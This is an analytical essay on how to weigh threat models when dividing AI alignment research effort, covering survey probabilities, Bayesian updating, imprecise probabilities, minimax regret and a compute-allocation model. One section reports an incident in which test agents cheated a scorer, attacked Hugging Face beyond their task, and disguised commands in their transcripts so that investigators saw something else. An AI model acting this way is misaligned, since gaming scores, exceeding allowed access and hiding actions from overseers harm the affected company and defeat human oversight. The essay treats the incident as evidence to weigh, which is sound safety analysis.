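The hidden-goals state can be split into two: one in which a single system takes over, and one in which many systems fail together. The 2020 survey drew much the same distinction. If both new states keep the payoffs of the old column and each of the three states has a probability of one third, oversight work is worth (10 + 2 + 2) / 3 = 4.67 points and detection is worth (1 + 8 + 8) / 3 = 5.67. Detection now ranks higher, even though we have no new evidence about AI.

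If someone divides visible failures into a versions and hidden goals into b versions, and gives every version equal weight, then p = a / (a + b). Whoever chooses the list can therefore reach any conclusion. For example, two versions of visible failures and three of hidden goals give p = 2/5, which produces an exact tie.

The obvious remedy is to require that subdividing a threat model leave its total probability unchanged. If hidden goals has a probability of 0.5, its two versions must share that 0.5 between them. This works for a researcher who already has a number for hidden goals. It doesn't help one who used equal weights because she had none. (Minimax regret needs no weights, though it can also change its answer when somebody alters the list of states.)

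The same problem can affect honest judgements. In 1978, the psychologists Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein removed several causes from a list of reasons why a car might not start, and people raised their estimate for "all other problems" by much less than they should have. Fox and Clemen found in 2005 that people assigning probabilities to a list of events lean towards equal shares, so their answers depend partly on what is listed.

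This makes the 2020 averages hard to interpret. Equal shares across six options would be about 17 percent each, and the mean for every named scenario was between 15 and 18 percent. Among only the three scenarios that resemble the example table's columns, visible failures gets between 29 and 37.5 percent of the total. This is below 0.4 and seems to favour detection, but the form had two options for hidden goals and one for visible failures. Individual answers varied widely, so respondents weren't just dividing by six, but nobody knows how much a different form would have changed the averages.

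### Scoring the forecasters

People trust weather forecasters' probabilities because they can check them. When a good forecaster predicts a 30 percent chance of rain, it rains about 30 percent of the time. A common measure for single events is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If an event happened, a forecaster who gave it 70 percent scores 0.09, and one who gave it 20 percent scores 0.64. Lower scores are better, and over hundreds of forecasts they distinguish skilled forecasters from lucky ones.

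Forecasts about threat models have almost no outcomes to be scored against. A catastrophe may leave nobody alive to score them, and if safety work prevents one, people may never find out which catastrophe they prevented. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) states that there is no scientific way to determine the odds that AI kills off humanity.

Forecasters can be scored on questions that resolve sooner, such as whether a developer will report by 2029 that a model it had released was hiding a goal acquired in ordinary training. A standing panel for such questions already exists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* presents the eighth round of this panel, which consists of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and successful forecasters. Its recent topics included robotics, security and AI research and development,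 and the panelists' record on these should be informative in a few years.

A good forecasting record would be less informative about p. Someone might predict the pace of progress in robotics very well and have no special insight into how training shapes a system's goals. Even the answer to a question about hidden goals shows only what happened in the systems of the time. To estimate p from that, a forecaster must still judge how much today's systems reveal about later ones, which researchers disagree about.

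### Evidence from the Hugging Face breach

New evidence should change p by the amount Bayes' rule gives, which is easiest to calculate with odds. If p is 0.4, the odds of visible failures against hidden goals are 2 to 3. Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the evidence if visible failures is correct, divided by its probability if hidden goals is correct. Evidence that is twice as likely under visible failures as under hidden goals changes the odds to 4 to 3, which raises p to 4/7, or about 0.57.

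The arithmetic is trivial, but agreeing on the ratio is much harder, as an incident from July 2026 illustrates. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an AI agent must exploit a particular weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string of text. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

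*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning.

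Many of the tasks were impossible to do in the intended way. Within hours of setting up a shared message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden string for any task, but they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. They later spent much of their effort trying to fool that scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to find out how the scorer worked.

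Much of this fits visible failures. The agents pursued a score at the expense of what it was meant to measure, and they wrote openly about doing so. They knew the attack was outside their task. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often reasoned about evading automated security checks, but only rarely and weakly about evading humans. Five weeks before their report, the AI risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh told Fortune (2026) that the incident showed no sign of scheming, in which a model only pretends to pursue its assigned goal. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also discusses the incident's lessons for alignment under the headings of reward hacking (getting a high score by unintended means) and persistence.

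Other findings fit hidden goals better. The agents developed a technique for making a transcript show one command while they ran another, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contained small tests of it. They built it to fool a scorer, but it altered the same records that human investigators later read. Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the group, and none of the agents tried to alert a human. Risking failure is odd behaviour for a system that pursues only its own high score, though one researcher told the investigators that the agents' training had included some cooperation with other agents, which may explain it.

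One could also argue that the incident should hardly move p. Clumsy cheating by present systems is weak evidence of whether a later system would behave well until people could no longer correct it. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *The Hugging Face Incident* lists features of the test that weaken it as evidence of any kind: it was a hacking test, which naturally suggests hacking, and OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards.

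So three people might read the same report and apply likelihood ratios of 2, 1 and one half. If they all started at p = 0.40 and made no arithmetic errors, they would end at 0.57, 0.40 and 0.25 respectively. The first would then favour oversight work by 6.6 points to 4, and the third would favour detection by 6.25 points to 4.

The investigation couldn't settle the matter because its scope excluded the most relevant questions, including how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. Wijk and colleagues also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

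It would be wrong to count 700 attacking agents as 700 pieces of evidence, because about 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of a single internal research model, and they were reading one another's messages. Two independent incidents, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would raise p from 0.40 to 0.73, but the second would have to involve a different model, and preferably a different developer.

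### Ranges of probability

A researcher who can't defend a single number for p may still defend a range. Philosophers and statisticians call this an *imprecise probability*, a set of probabilities that represents a person's state of belief. Suppose a research group rules out values of p below 0.3 or above 0.6 but has no further opinion. Each direction then has a range of expected values. These values and the payoffs behind them are illustrative.

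| Research direction | Lowest expected value | Highest expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight work | 4.4 (at p = 0.3) | 6.8 (at p = 0.6) |
| Hidden-goal detection | 3.8 (at p = 0.6) | 5.9 (at p = 0.3) |
| General tools | 5 | 5 |

Expected value is enough to choose an option when p is a single number, but the group needs another rule when p is a range. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed that a person may choose any option that is best for at least one probability in the range. His rule permits oversight work and detection but excludes general tools, which are never best. A more cautious rule, which the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler defended in 1989, picks the option whose lowest expected value across the range is highest. That rule selects general tools, whose lowest expected value is 5 points, compared with 4.4 and 3.8 for the other two options.

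The two rules therefore give opposite advice about general tools. The cautious rule is somewhat less appealing once the group can divide its researchers. Assigning fifty to oversight and fifty to detection has an expected value of 5 + 0.5p, which is above 5 for every p in the range.

Evidence updates every probability in a range. With a likelihood ratio of 2, the range from 0.3 to 0.6 becomes 0.46 to 0.75. All of it is above 0.4, so the group could now choose oversight work. If the group can agree only that the ratio is between one half and 2, the range widens to 0.18 to 0.75, and its members are further from a decision than before they read about the incident.

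The range also has to be estimated. A group that isn't sure whether its lower limit should be 0.3 or 0.42 has much the same problem as a person who isn't sure about p, and the choice between directions depends on which limit it uses. But a range shows more clearly than a single number that the estimate is a guess.

### The dispute over sharp probabilities

Some philosophers think a rational person should always have a single, or *sharp*, probability. Elga made a well-known argument for this in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010). Suppose a person is offered two bets on a claim, one right after the other. The first loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. The second wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees a $5 gain, so refusing both seems irrational. Someone with a sharp probability will always want at least one of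 the bets, but someone whose probability runs from 0.1 to 0.8 can find a reason to refuse each one as it comes.

A research funder could make the same mistake. Suppose the funder's range for p is 0.3 to 0.6 and it assigns 50 researchers in January and 50 in June. In January it prefers general tools to oversight work, because p might be as low as 0.3. In June it prefers general tools to detection, because p might be as high as 0.6. These choices yield 5 points in either state. Choosing oversight work in January and detection in June would have yielded 5.5 points under visible failures and 5 under hidden goals, so the funder's caution left it worse off in one state and no better off in the other.

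Defenders of imprecise probabilities reply that the funder should judge the year's decisions together, which would show that refusing both options is the worse plan. Elga anticipated this reply and objected that the second choice would then depend on a bet the person has already refused, even though that bet no longer affects what she stands to gain or lose. This dependence seems to matter little for a funder, since foundations routinely plan whole portfolios and it is normal for this year's grants to depend on last year's.

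The main argument for using sets of probabilities is that a single number is more precise than the evidence supports, a view Joyce defended in 2010. For example, a person might give heads a probability of 0.5 both for a coin that landed heads in half of ten thousand tosses and for a coin of unknown bias, but she knows far more about the first. Ten heads in a row should therefore hardly change her view of the first coin, but might change her view of the second a lot.

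Someone who assigns a single probability to heads for each coin can still represent the difference between the two coins through her beliefs about their bias, which are narrow for the first coin and wide for the second. Threat models have no stable frequency that more trials would reveal, so it is less clear what the wide set of beliefs would be about.

People's reactions to small improvements also support using sets of probabilities. If a funder's p were exactly 0.4, oversight and detection would tie, and one extra researcher for oversight should settle the choice. But many people who can't decide between two research directions wouldn't feel that one extra researcher settled it. A range from 0.3 to 0.6 explains this reaction, because the extra researcher wouldn't make oversight the better choice at every p in the range.

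Greaves raised a deeper worry in *Cluelessness* (2016). Any action has consequences far into the future that nobody can foresee. Often these effects cancel out in expectation, because there is no reason to think they are more likely to be good than bad. But in what Greaves calls *complex cluelessness*, there are specific reasons to expect good effects and specific reasons to expect bad ones, with no clear way to weigh them. For instance, a charity that saves lives also changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that this makes the future better and that it makes it worse.

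Alignment work has this problem because better oversight might make AI systems safer but also makes them more useful, which could bring dangerous systems sooner. Suppose this side effect lowers the value of oversight work by anywhere from 0 to 5 points. At p = 0.5, the expected value of oversight is then between 1 and 6. Detection's expected value of 4.5 falls within that range, so knowing p exactly would not settle which is better.

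Mogensen reached a stronger conclusion in *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021) by combining imprecise probabilities with a permissive rule, which allows any option unless another is better under every probability assignment in the set. He argued that someone who cares impartially about all consequences might then be unable to say that she ought to give to a charity that prevents malaria rather than one that grants wishes to sick children. If that is right, the same rule seems unable to settle the choice between two kinds of alignment research.

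DiGiovanni (2025), in *The challenge of unawareness for impartial altruist action guidance*, adds that people haven't thought of many of the relevant possibilities, or know them only as vague categories. A person can assign probability to a threat model she hasn't thought of only by including it in a catch-all category such as "other". DiGiovanni argues that the resulting probabilities are so imprecise that the comparison between two actions is often indeterminate for someone with impartial aims.

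These arguments are strongest when the aim is to improve the whole of the future. The payoffs in the example table are much narrower, since they are percentage-point reductions in the probability of catastrophe. A funder can accept everything that Mogensen and DiGiovanni claim about the far future and still ask which direction reduces that probability more. This question has fewer unknowns, though they include the side effect on speed and the 20 percent for "other". But the funder needs a separate reason to care about the narrower aim. Most people would say that preventing the deaths of everyone now alive is reason enough, but an impartial altruist of the kind DiGiovanni has in mind must also consider effects on the far future.

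### What the numbers can still be used for

A probability for a threat model is usable when the choice doesn't depend on details that nobody can defend. A researcher can test this by writing down her range for p, then redoing the comparison with hidden goals divided in two, with a column for "both", and with a catch-all state. When she divides a threat model, its total probability stays fixed. If oversight work wins every time, the vagueness of p is no reason to hesitate. A range of 0.7 to 0.9 would probably pass, at least with payoffs like those in the example table.

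Probabilities also help identify what people disagree about. When two researchers both say "hidden goals are a serious risk," one may mean 10 percent and the other 80 percent. If they compare likelihood ratios for the Hugging Face breach, they might find that they agree about what happened but disagree about whether present systems resemble later ones, and they could design an experiment on that question. Calibration hardly matters for this purpose, as long as both researchers are estimating the probability of the same thing.

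Other common uses of these probabilities aren't justified. A survey average is not a sound value for p, because it depends on who replied, how many options the form had and how much safety work respondents assumed. Equal weights aren't a neutral starting point. A lead of a few tenths of a point is far smaller than the error in the inputs. A p of 0.6 doesn't justify giving oversight 60 percent of the budget, since maximizing expected value would give it the whole budget if payoffs are proportional to spending.

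A funder whose range runs from 0.3 to 0.6 fails the test for all three directions and still has money to allocate.

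## Minimax regret, with and without the option to divide effort

Minimax regret can allocate that money without using p. It needs a list of states and the payoff of each option in each state.

In the example table, the best payoff is 10 points under visible failures (from oversight work) and 8 under hidden goals (from detection). Each entry's regret is the best payoff in its column minus the entry itself. General tools, for instance, have a regret of 10 − 5 = 5 under visible failures and 8 − 5 = 3 under hidden goals. The payoffs are illustrative, so the regrets are too.

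| Research direction | Regret if visible failures is correct | Regret if hidden goals is correct | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight work | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Hidden-goal detection | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| General tools | 5 | 3 | 5 |

A funder who has to assign all 100 researchers to one direction would pick general tools under minimax regret, because they have the smallest maximum regret (last column). General tools never have the highest expected value, whatever p is, so the two rules always disagree here. But a small change in the scores would change the minimax regret choice. If general tools were worth 3 points under visible failures instead of 5, their largest regret would be 7 and the funder would pick oversight work.

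### How maximin differs

Maximin also picks general tools, because their worst payoff is 5, compared with 2 for oversight work and 1 for detection. Unlike minimax regret, maximin doesn't compare payoffs with what the field could have achieved in each state.

The two rules can pick different options when some state is bad for every option. Anthropic's pessimistic scenario would be such a state. Suppose that in it, oversight work lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.1 points, general tools lower it by 0.05 and detection doesn't lower it at all. Every direction now has its worst payoff in this state, so maximin picks oversight work for a gain of 0.05 points, and the other two columns don't affect the choice. Minimax regret still picks general tools, because no direction can fall short of the best one by more than 0.1 points in the new state.

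Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, count this as a main attraction of minimax regret for people planning electricity networks and other long-lived infrastructure. They also compared the rules on problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios, drawing every cost at random between 0 and 1. Choosing the option with the lowest worst-case cost, which is maximin applied to costs, gave an average cost of 0.343. Minimax regret gave 0.329, close to the 0.325 from minimising expected cost. The gap is larger in the example table, where the best option in one column is poor in the other. At p = 0.5, general tools are worth one point less than oversight work.

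Savage also objected that in some cases no amount of evidence would change what a maximin chooser does, a complaint Manski (2019) quotes in *Econometrics for Decision Making*. The table with the pessimistic state is one of those cases. Suppose a study that is right 80 percent of the time points to hidden goals. A maximin funder would still put everyone on oversight work, because each researcher moved to detection would lower the worst payoff below 0.1. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2025), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, prove a similar result for a large class of policy decisions, in which maximin keeps the status quo whatever the data show.

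### Dividing effort between two directions

Most funders can pay for more than one direction. Let x be the share of researchers on oversight work, with the rest on detection and nobody, for now, on general tools. If payoffs are proportional to effort, the regret is 9(1 − x) under visible failures and 6x under hidden goals. Moving people to oversight lowers the first and raises the second, so the larger of the two is as small as possible when they are equal:

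9(1 − x) = 6x, which gives x = 0.6.

Assigning sixty researchers to oversight work and forty to detection would yield 6.4 points under visible failures and 4.4 under hidden goals. The regret is 3.6 in both states, while the largest regret for general tools is 5.

The economist Charles Manski derived the general formula for two options, a and b, and restates it in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022). Let M_a be the largest amount by which a beats b in any state, and M_b the largest amount by which b beats a. Then:

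- the share of effort for b is M_b / (M_a + M_b)
- the largest regret is M_a × M_b / (M_a + M_b)

With oversight work as a and detection as b, M_a is 9 and M_b is 6. Detection gets 6/15, or 40 percent, and the regret is (9 × 6)/(9 + 6) = 3.6. If each option is better than the other in at least one state, both shares are above zero, so a funder who follows this rule always divides the money.

Manski's reasoning is easiest to follow in a medical case, where a planner must choose between treatments A and B for a large group of patients. Giving everyone A avoids the mistake of using B when A is better, but if B is better, every patient gets the worse treatment. Splitting the patients between A and B guarantees that some get the worse treatment, but ensures that not all of them do.

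A funder who can divide effort can rule out general tools, because splitting the same effort evenly between oversight work and detection does at least as much good in each state.

The best division is sensitive to small changes in the payoffs. Suppose one entry changed by one point, so that general tools were worth 6 points under visible failures and still 5 under hidden goals. The best division would then put about 86 percent of researchers on general tools, up from none, with 14 percent on oversight work and nobody on detection. Regret would be about 3.4 in each state. Since the largest regret was 3.6 before the change, a funder who kept the old split would lose little, but the change would matter much more to a research group whose budget depends on the split.

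Maximin also leads to divided effort in the example table. If a share x of researchers works on oversight and the rest work on detection, the payoff is 1 + 9x under visible failures and 8 − 6x under hidden goals. The lower of these payoffs is highest when the two are equal, at x = 7/15. About 47 percent of researchers would then work on oversight and 53 percent on detection, for 5.2 points in each state.

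Maximin diversifies in the example table because oversight work does worst under hidden goals and detection does worst under visible failures. Manski's finding that maximin usually doesn't diversify applies when both options can do their worst in the same state. Suppose the field knew only that oversight is worth between 2 and 10 points and detection between 1 and 8, and that any combination was possible. Maximin would then assign everyone to oversight, since 2 is more than 1, while minimax regret would still assign 60% to oversight and 40% to detection. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski 2026) gives the formula for this case, which depends only on the two extreme combinations, (10, 1) and (2, 8). These are the columns of the example table.

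The minimax regret plan can also depend on evidence. If the funder can wait for the 80 percent study, the best plan is to put everyone on oversight work after a result favouring visible failures, and 91 percent on detection after a result favouring hidden goals. This reduces the largest expected regret from 3.6 to about 1.6. However, Montiel Olea and colleagues show that when the data leave enough doubt about which policy is better, infinitely many plans can have the smallest possible maximum regret, and some lead to quite different policies from the same data.

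### The probability behind the split

The 60/40 split was calculated without p, but we can recover a probability from it, p = 0.4. An option's *expected regret* is the average of its regrets, weighted by the probability of each state. At p = 0.4, expected regret is 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 for oversight work, 0.4 × 9 = 3.6 for detection, and 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 3 = 3.8 for general tools.

At that p, no division of effort has an expected regret below 3.6. Since an option's largest regret can't be smaller than its expected regret, no division can have a largest regret below 3.6 either. The 60/40 split has a largest regret of exactly 3.6, so no division does better.

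Statisticians call p = 0.4 the *least favourable prior*, the probability at which the field's lowest achievable expected regret is highest. Learning the true state is therefore also worth most at this probability. The problem can be pictured as a game against an opponent who picks the state to maximise the field's regret. The mathematician John Milnor wrote an early axiomatic study of decision rules in these terms, *Games Against Nature* (1951).

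The 0.4 comes entirely from the payoffs, so it should not be read as an estimate of p. A better detection method would raise it, even though such a method is no evidence that failures will be visible. Using 0.4 as a prior would not determine the split either, because a funder who believed that p was 0.4 would be indifferent between putting all 100 researchers on oversight, all 100 on detection, or any split in between.

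The 60/40 split has some appeal as a compromise. The two researchers who put p at 0.2 and 0.7 would disagree about which direction to fund, but each would expect the split to do only 1.8 points worse than her own favourite. Each would expect a larger loss if all the researchers went to the other's favourite, so they might well settle for the split.

The 60/40 split is a poor compromise when the parties broadly agree. If they all put p between 0.6 and 0.9, the split sacrifices between 1.2 and 3 points to guard against a state they all consider less likely. Manski mentions a hybrid rule for people with partial beliefs, which minimises the largest expected regret over the probabilities they consider possible. With a range of 0.6 to 0.9, this rule puts all effort into oversight work. With a range of 0.3 to 0.6, it gives 60/40 again, as it does for any range that includes 0.4. The hybrid rule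 therefore selects an allocation for the funder with the 0.3 to 0.6 range, who had no single best direction under expected value.

When the funder can't divide effort, there may be no prior that would justify the minimax regret choice, as with general tools here. Anderson and Zachary construct another such case, with three scenarios, in reply to the claim that minimax rules resemble giving every scenario equal weight.

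### Options that nobody chooses

Suppose detection work is impossible, perhaps because no developer will give researchers access to its models' internal computation. The funder must pick either oversight work or general tools for all 100 researchers. The best payoff under hidden goals is now 5, from general tools. Oversight work has regrets of 0 and 3, and general tools have regrets of 5 and 0, so the funder picks oversight.

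Then a developer grants access, which makes detection work possible. The best payoff under hidden goals rises to 8, so the regret of oversight work there rises to 6, and the funder switches to general tools. The funder still puts no effort into detection, but adding it as an option reversed the choice between oversight work and general tools.

The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954. He thought a reasonable rule should satisfy the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which says that adding an option should not change the choice among the existing ones unless the new option is itself chosen. Maximin satisfies this condition because an option's worst payoff doesn't depend on the other options, but minimax regret violates it. In the example table, oversight work beats detection or general tools when either is the only alternative, but loses when all three are available.

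Even when the funder can divide effort, adding an option that nobody uses can change the allocation. In the altered table, where general tools are worth 6 and 5, the funder would put 57 percent of researchers on oversight work and the rest on general tools if detection were unavailable. When detection is available, the share for oversight falls to 14 percent, though still nobody works on detection.

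This gives applicants a way to manipulate the result. Suppose a group that wants money for oversight work also submits a speculative project, which it claims is worth 12 points under visible failures and 1 under hidden goals. The largest regrets become:

- 6 for oversight work
- 7 for general tools
- 7 for the speculative project
- 11 for detection

A funder who can pick only one direction now picks oversight work instead of general tools, and the group never has to carry out the project. Anderson and Zachary prove that adding a suitably designed alternative can make any option the minimax-regret choice, as long as that option is the single best one in some scenario. They suggest that measuring shortfall from the median option, instead of the best, would be harder to exploit. It wouldn't help in this small example, because adding a fourth option shifts the median enough for oversight work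 to win anyway.

The concern is practical because Britain's electricity system operator used minimax regret in its yearly decisions about which reinforcements to the transmission network should go ahead. The rule appeals to public bodies partly because a clear-cut procedure protects them from accusations of favouritism. Anderson and Zachary give an invented example with three projects, X, Y and Z, in which the planner approves only Y when Z is on the list, but both X and Y when it isn't.

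In another of their examples, two identical projects each waste 3 units of money in scenario A, while skipping either one costs 4 units in scenario B. A planner who considers one project by itself has a maximum regret of 3 if she approves it and 4 if she rejects it, so she approves it, and then approves the other for the same reason. If she considers them together, her maximum regret is 6 if she approves both, 8 if she rejects both, and 4 if she approves only one, so she approves one. Two foundations that apply the rule separately could therefore fund more of something than either would want if it controlled both budgets, and a hundred researchers who each apply it to their own careers could all choose to work on general tools.

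### Adding and splitting threat models

The answer also depends on which states are listed. Suppose someone adds a third threat model, a far-fetched one in which only detection helps and is worth 12 points. Oversight work and general tools each have a regret of 12 in this state. Detection's largest regret is still 9, so a funder who must pick one direction now picks detection, which had the worst score before. A funder who can divide effort raises detection's share from 40 to 57 percent.

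Minimax regret gives the new threat model as much influence as any other state, whether its probability is one in ten or one in a billion. Expected value would give a one-in-a-billion state almost no influence. The hidden goals column no longer affects the divided answer, because regret in the far-fetched state is always at least as large. Anderson and Zachary prove more generally that when the decision is a single number, such as the share of effort for oversight work, at most two scenarios determine the answer, however many are on the list. A field that carefully described fifty threat models could find that forty-eight had no effect. Anderson and Zachary conclude that the method often replaces arbitrary probabilities with an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios.

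They propose separating core scenarios from extreme ones and requiring that an extreme scenario be no more probable than the core scenario it belongs to. The planner then minimises the largest expected regret over all the probabilities this allows. If the far-fetched state can be at most as probable as hidden goals, the best division of the 100 researchers is 50/50. If it can be at most a tenth as probable, the best division is 58/42, close to the original 60/40. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) develops another variant that gives less plausible possibilities less weight. A weight of one tenth on the far-fetched state would reduce its regret from 12 to 1.2 and leave the 60/40 split unchanged. Both remedies again depend on judgements of likelihood, though "at most a tenth as probable" is easier to defend than an exact p.

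Copying a state, by contrast, does not change the maximum regret of any option. If hidden goals is split into two threat models with the same payoffs, some regrets appear twice, but the largest stays the same. Equal weights lack this property, and the same split was enough to make detection rank above oversight work.

The protection covers only exact copies. Suppose the hidden goals column is an average over two equally likely versions. Oversight work and detection are worth 4 points each in the first, and 0 and 12 in the second. The averages are still 2 and 8, and general tools are worth 5 in both versions. But if the table lists the versions separately, the regret of oversight work reaches 12, and detection's share of a divided budget rises from 40 to 57 percent, even though nobody's beliefs have changed. Every entry in a realistic table would be an average over details like these, so the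 result depends partly on how much detail the compiler included. Expected values wouldn't change, provided the original state's probability was split equally between the two versions.

### Axioms and replies

Savage's own axioms support expected value. Later theorists looked for axioms that would support minimax regret, and Stoye (2011) brought their results into one framework in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*. According to Anderson and Zachary, anyone who accepts all eight of Stoye's axioms must use minimax regret.

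His axioms can't include the independence of irrelevant alternatives in full. Under one of the weaker conditions he uses instead, a new option may change the choice among the old ones only if it is better than all of them in some state. This limits Chernoff's objection. *Maximin Safety* (2015) points out that the condition rules out the *decoy effect*, in which adding a plainly inferior product makes shoppers prefer a similar but better one. The condition also limits manipulation. To change the choice, the group with the speculative project had to claim 12 points under visible failures, more than any existing direction offers, and a funder could check that claim. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026), which builds on Stoye's work, assumes a version of the condition.

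Anderson and Zachary prove that when there are at least three options, any rule that ranks them by a continuous, non-decreasing function of their regrets and satisfies full independence is equivalent to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities. Chernoff's objection therefore applies to the whole family of regret rules, and a funder who finds it decisive must use either expected value or a rule, such as maximin, that doesn't involve regret.

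Minimax regret also satisfies *symmetry*, which roughly means that relabeling the states makes no difference. This is sensible for someone who has no idea which threat model is correct. A researcher who thinks hidden goals are nine times as likely as visible failures should reject it, since swapping the two columns would matter a lot to her. For alignment, symmetry is probably a bigger problem than the rule's dependence on irrelevant alternatives, because nearly everyone in the field thinks some threat models are more plausible than others, even if they can't agree on numbers.

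Manski defends the rule against Chernoff in *Econometrics for Decision Making*. He remarks that Chernoff reported a strong feeling that irrelevant options shouldn't matter but never explained why. He also cites the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in 1993 that such consistency conditions can't be judged without knowing the context. One of Sen's examples is a polite guest who leaves the last apple in the bowl but would have taken one if there had been two. To Manski, what matters is whether violating the condition makes anyone worse off. He observes that when minimax regret selects a single option, no other available option is at least as good in every state and better in some. This holds in the example table, where the rule selects general tools only when the funder can't use the even split that outperforms them.

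This reply shows that minimax regret avoids one kind of plain mistake, but expected value with positive probabilities avoids it too. The reply also leaves open why regret should matter here. Under hidden goals, oversight work lowers the probability of catastrophe by 2 points whether or not the field could have worked on detection instead, so the unused option makes the people whose lives depend on the result neither safer nor less safe. A defender can answer that regret measures how much is lost by not knowing the true state, and that this loss is larger when a better option exists. That is a reason to consider regret when deciding how much to spend on learning the true state, but a weaker reason to use it when choosing what to do without that knowledge.

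Manski's 2026 paper puts less weight on axioms. He argues that theorems like Savage's can be used to interpret choices but not to prescribe them. The probabilities in Savage's theorem are constructed from a pattern of hypothetical choices and need not have any connection to the world. Manski would rather start with what the decision maker values, which actions are possible and which states are credible, and then look for a reasonable rule. He accepts that no rule can be called optimal when each option is better in some state.

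Manski also has an answer to the far-fetched threat model. He accepts that the list of states is subjective, but says researchers should build it by combining plausible theory with the available data, which would exclude a threat model without that support. His closest parallel to alignment is climate policy, where several dozen groups run models with different assumptions and nobody has established which is best. In 2021, he and two colleagues proposed that planners treat every credible model as possibly correct and use minimax regret to weigh the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming.

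Climate modellers can compare their models with past temperatures, although this hasn't shown which model is best. Threat models have no comparable record, so the same researchers who disagree about p would have to decide which ones are credible. Manski doubts that credibility has a deep definition. Whoever drew up the list would also have to either include or exclude each threat model, whereas an expected-value calculation can give it a small probability. In the example with the far-fetched state, including that state moves 17 of the 100 researchers from oversight work to detection. Manski also says explicitly that decision theory deals only with possibilities that people have thought of.

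## Minimax regret used to set a laboratory's share of computing power for safety research

Minimax regret can also help decide how much safety research to do, before anyone chooses which problems to study. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) applies the rule to an AI laboratory that divides its computing power among capability research (which produces stronger models), safety research and serving customers. Most of this working paper is about whether customers or capability researchers should give up the computing power that extra safety research needs. In the part that uses minimax regret, a regulator must set the three shares before learning how safety research works.

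### The laboratory and the regulator

The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms the best human experts at virtually all mental work. If nobody intervenes, the laboratory gives 50 percent of its computing power to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers, and the period lasts 18 months. This "full speed" path has a 75 percent probability of catastrophe, which here means that people irreversibly lose control over AI.

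The 18-month and 75 percent figures come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of regulatory proposals by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. The group said it was highly uncertain about takeoff speed and the difficulty of alignment, and offered its numbers "for the sake of example".

The laboratory's computing power doubles every six months. The speed of capability research is proportional to the square root of the computing power it receives, so halving its share cuts its speed to about 71 percent of what it would otherwise be at the same date and level of capability. The takeoff period then ends 4.1 months later.

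Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which multiplies the monthly risk of catastrophe (the *hazard*) by e^(−S). Raising S by 0.69 halves the hazard, which takes about eight months at the usual 5 percent share. If safety research gets a share s instead, knowledge accumulates at this multiple of the usual rate:

½ + ½√(s / 0.05)

The first ½ stands for learning that needs no dedicated computing power, such as studying how released models behave. Nearly tripling the safety share, from 5 to 14.5 percent, therefore speeds up learning by only 35 percent. Even so, by month 18 the hazard is 42 percent lower than at the usual share.

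Slower capability research gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate before each stronger model arrives. It also exposes people to already dangerous models for longer, so its net effect on risk depends on how productive safety research is.

The regulator wants the lowest possible probability of catastrophe, within two limits. First, no capability milestone may arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival might otherwise overtake the laboratory. Second, a *service budget* caps the value that customers lose. In the main case, the cap is 11.5 percent of what customers would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth. If capability research keeps its 50 percent, this budget lets the regulator cut the customers' share from 45 to about 35 percent and raise safety research to nearly 15 percent.

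How much customers lose from a delay depends on whether they can be served with the computing power freed at the end of the period, when the laboratory no longer needs capability research. If they can, their share rises to 95 percent, and every month of delay is a large loss. If they can't, their share stays at 45 percent, and they lose only by waiting longer for better models.

### Thirteen possible technologies

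Gan considers 13 "technologies", which are states in the sense used for the example table. Each is a different account of how safety research works. The accounts differ in how productive the research is, how well its results carry over to stronger models, whether it benefits from growth in computing power, and whether danger continues after the takeoff period. In three of them, safety research also speeds up capability research, an effect called *capability spillover*.

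The regulator must choose constant shares that respect both limits in all 13 technologies. It chooses from a grid of 11,804 divisions, spaced half a percentage point apart. Regret in each technology is the probability of catastrophe under the chosen division minus the lowest probability that a regulator who knew the technology could have achieved on the same grid.

With the 11.5 percent budget, and if freed computing power can serve customers, minimax regret selects 50 percent for capability research, 14.5 percent for safety research and 35.5 percent for customers. The results of this division, shown in the table, all depend on assumed hazards.

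| Technology | Probability of catastrophe at full speed (%) | Under the chosen division (%) | Regret (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75.00 | 58.05 | 0.00 |
| Safety research a quarter as productive | 97.92 | 96.75 | 0.00 |
| Half as productive | 93.54 | 88.38 | 0.00 |
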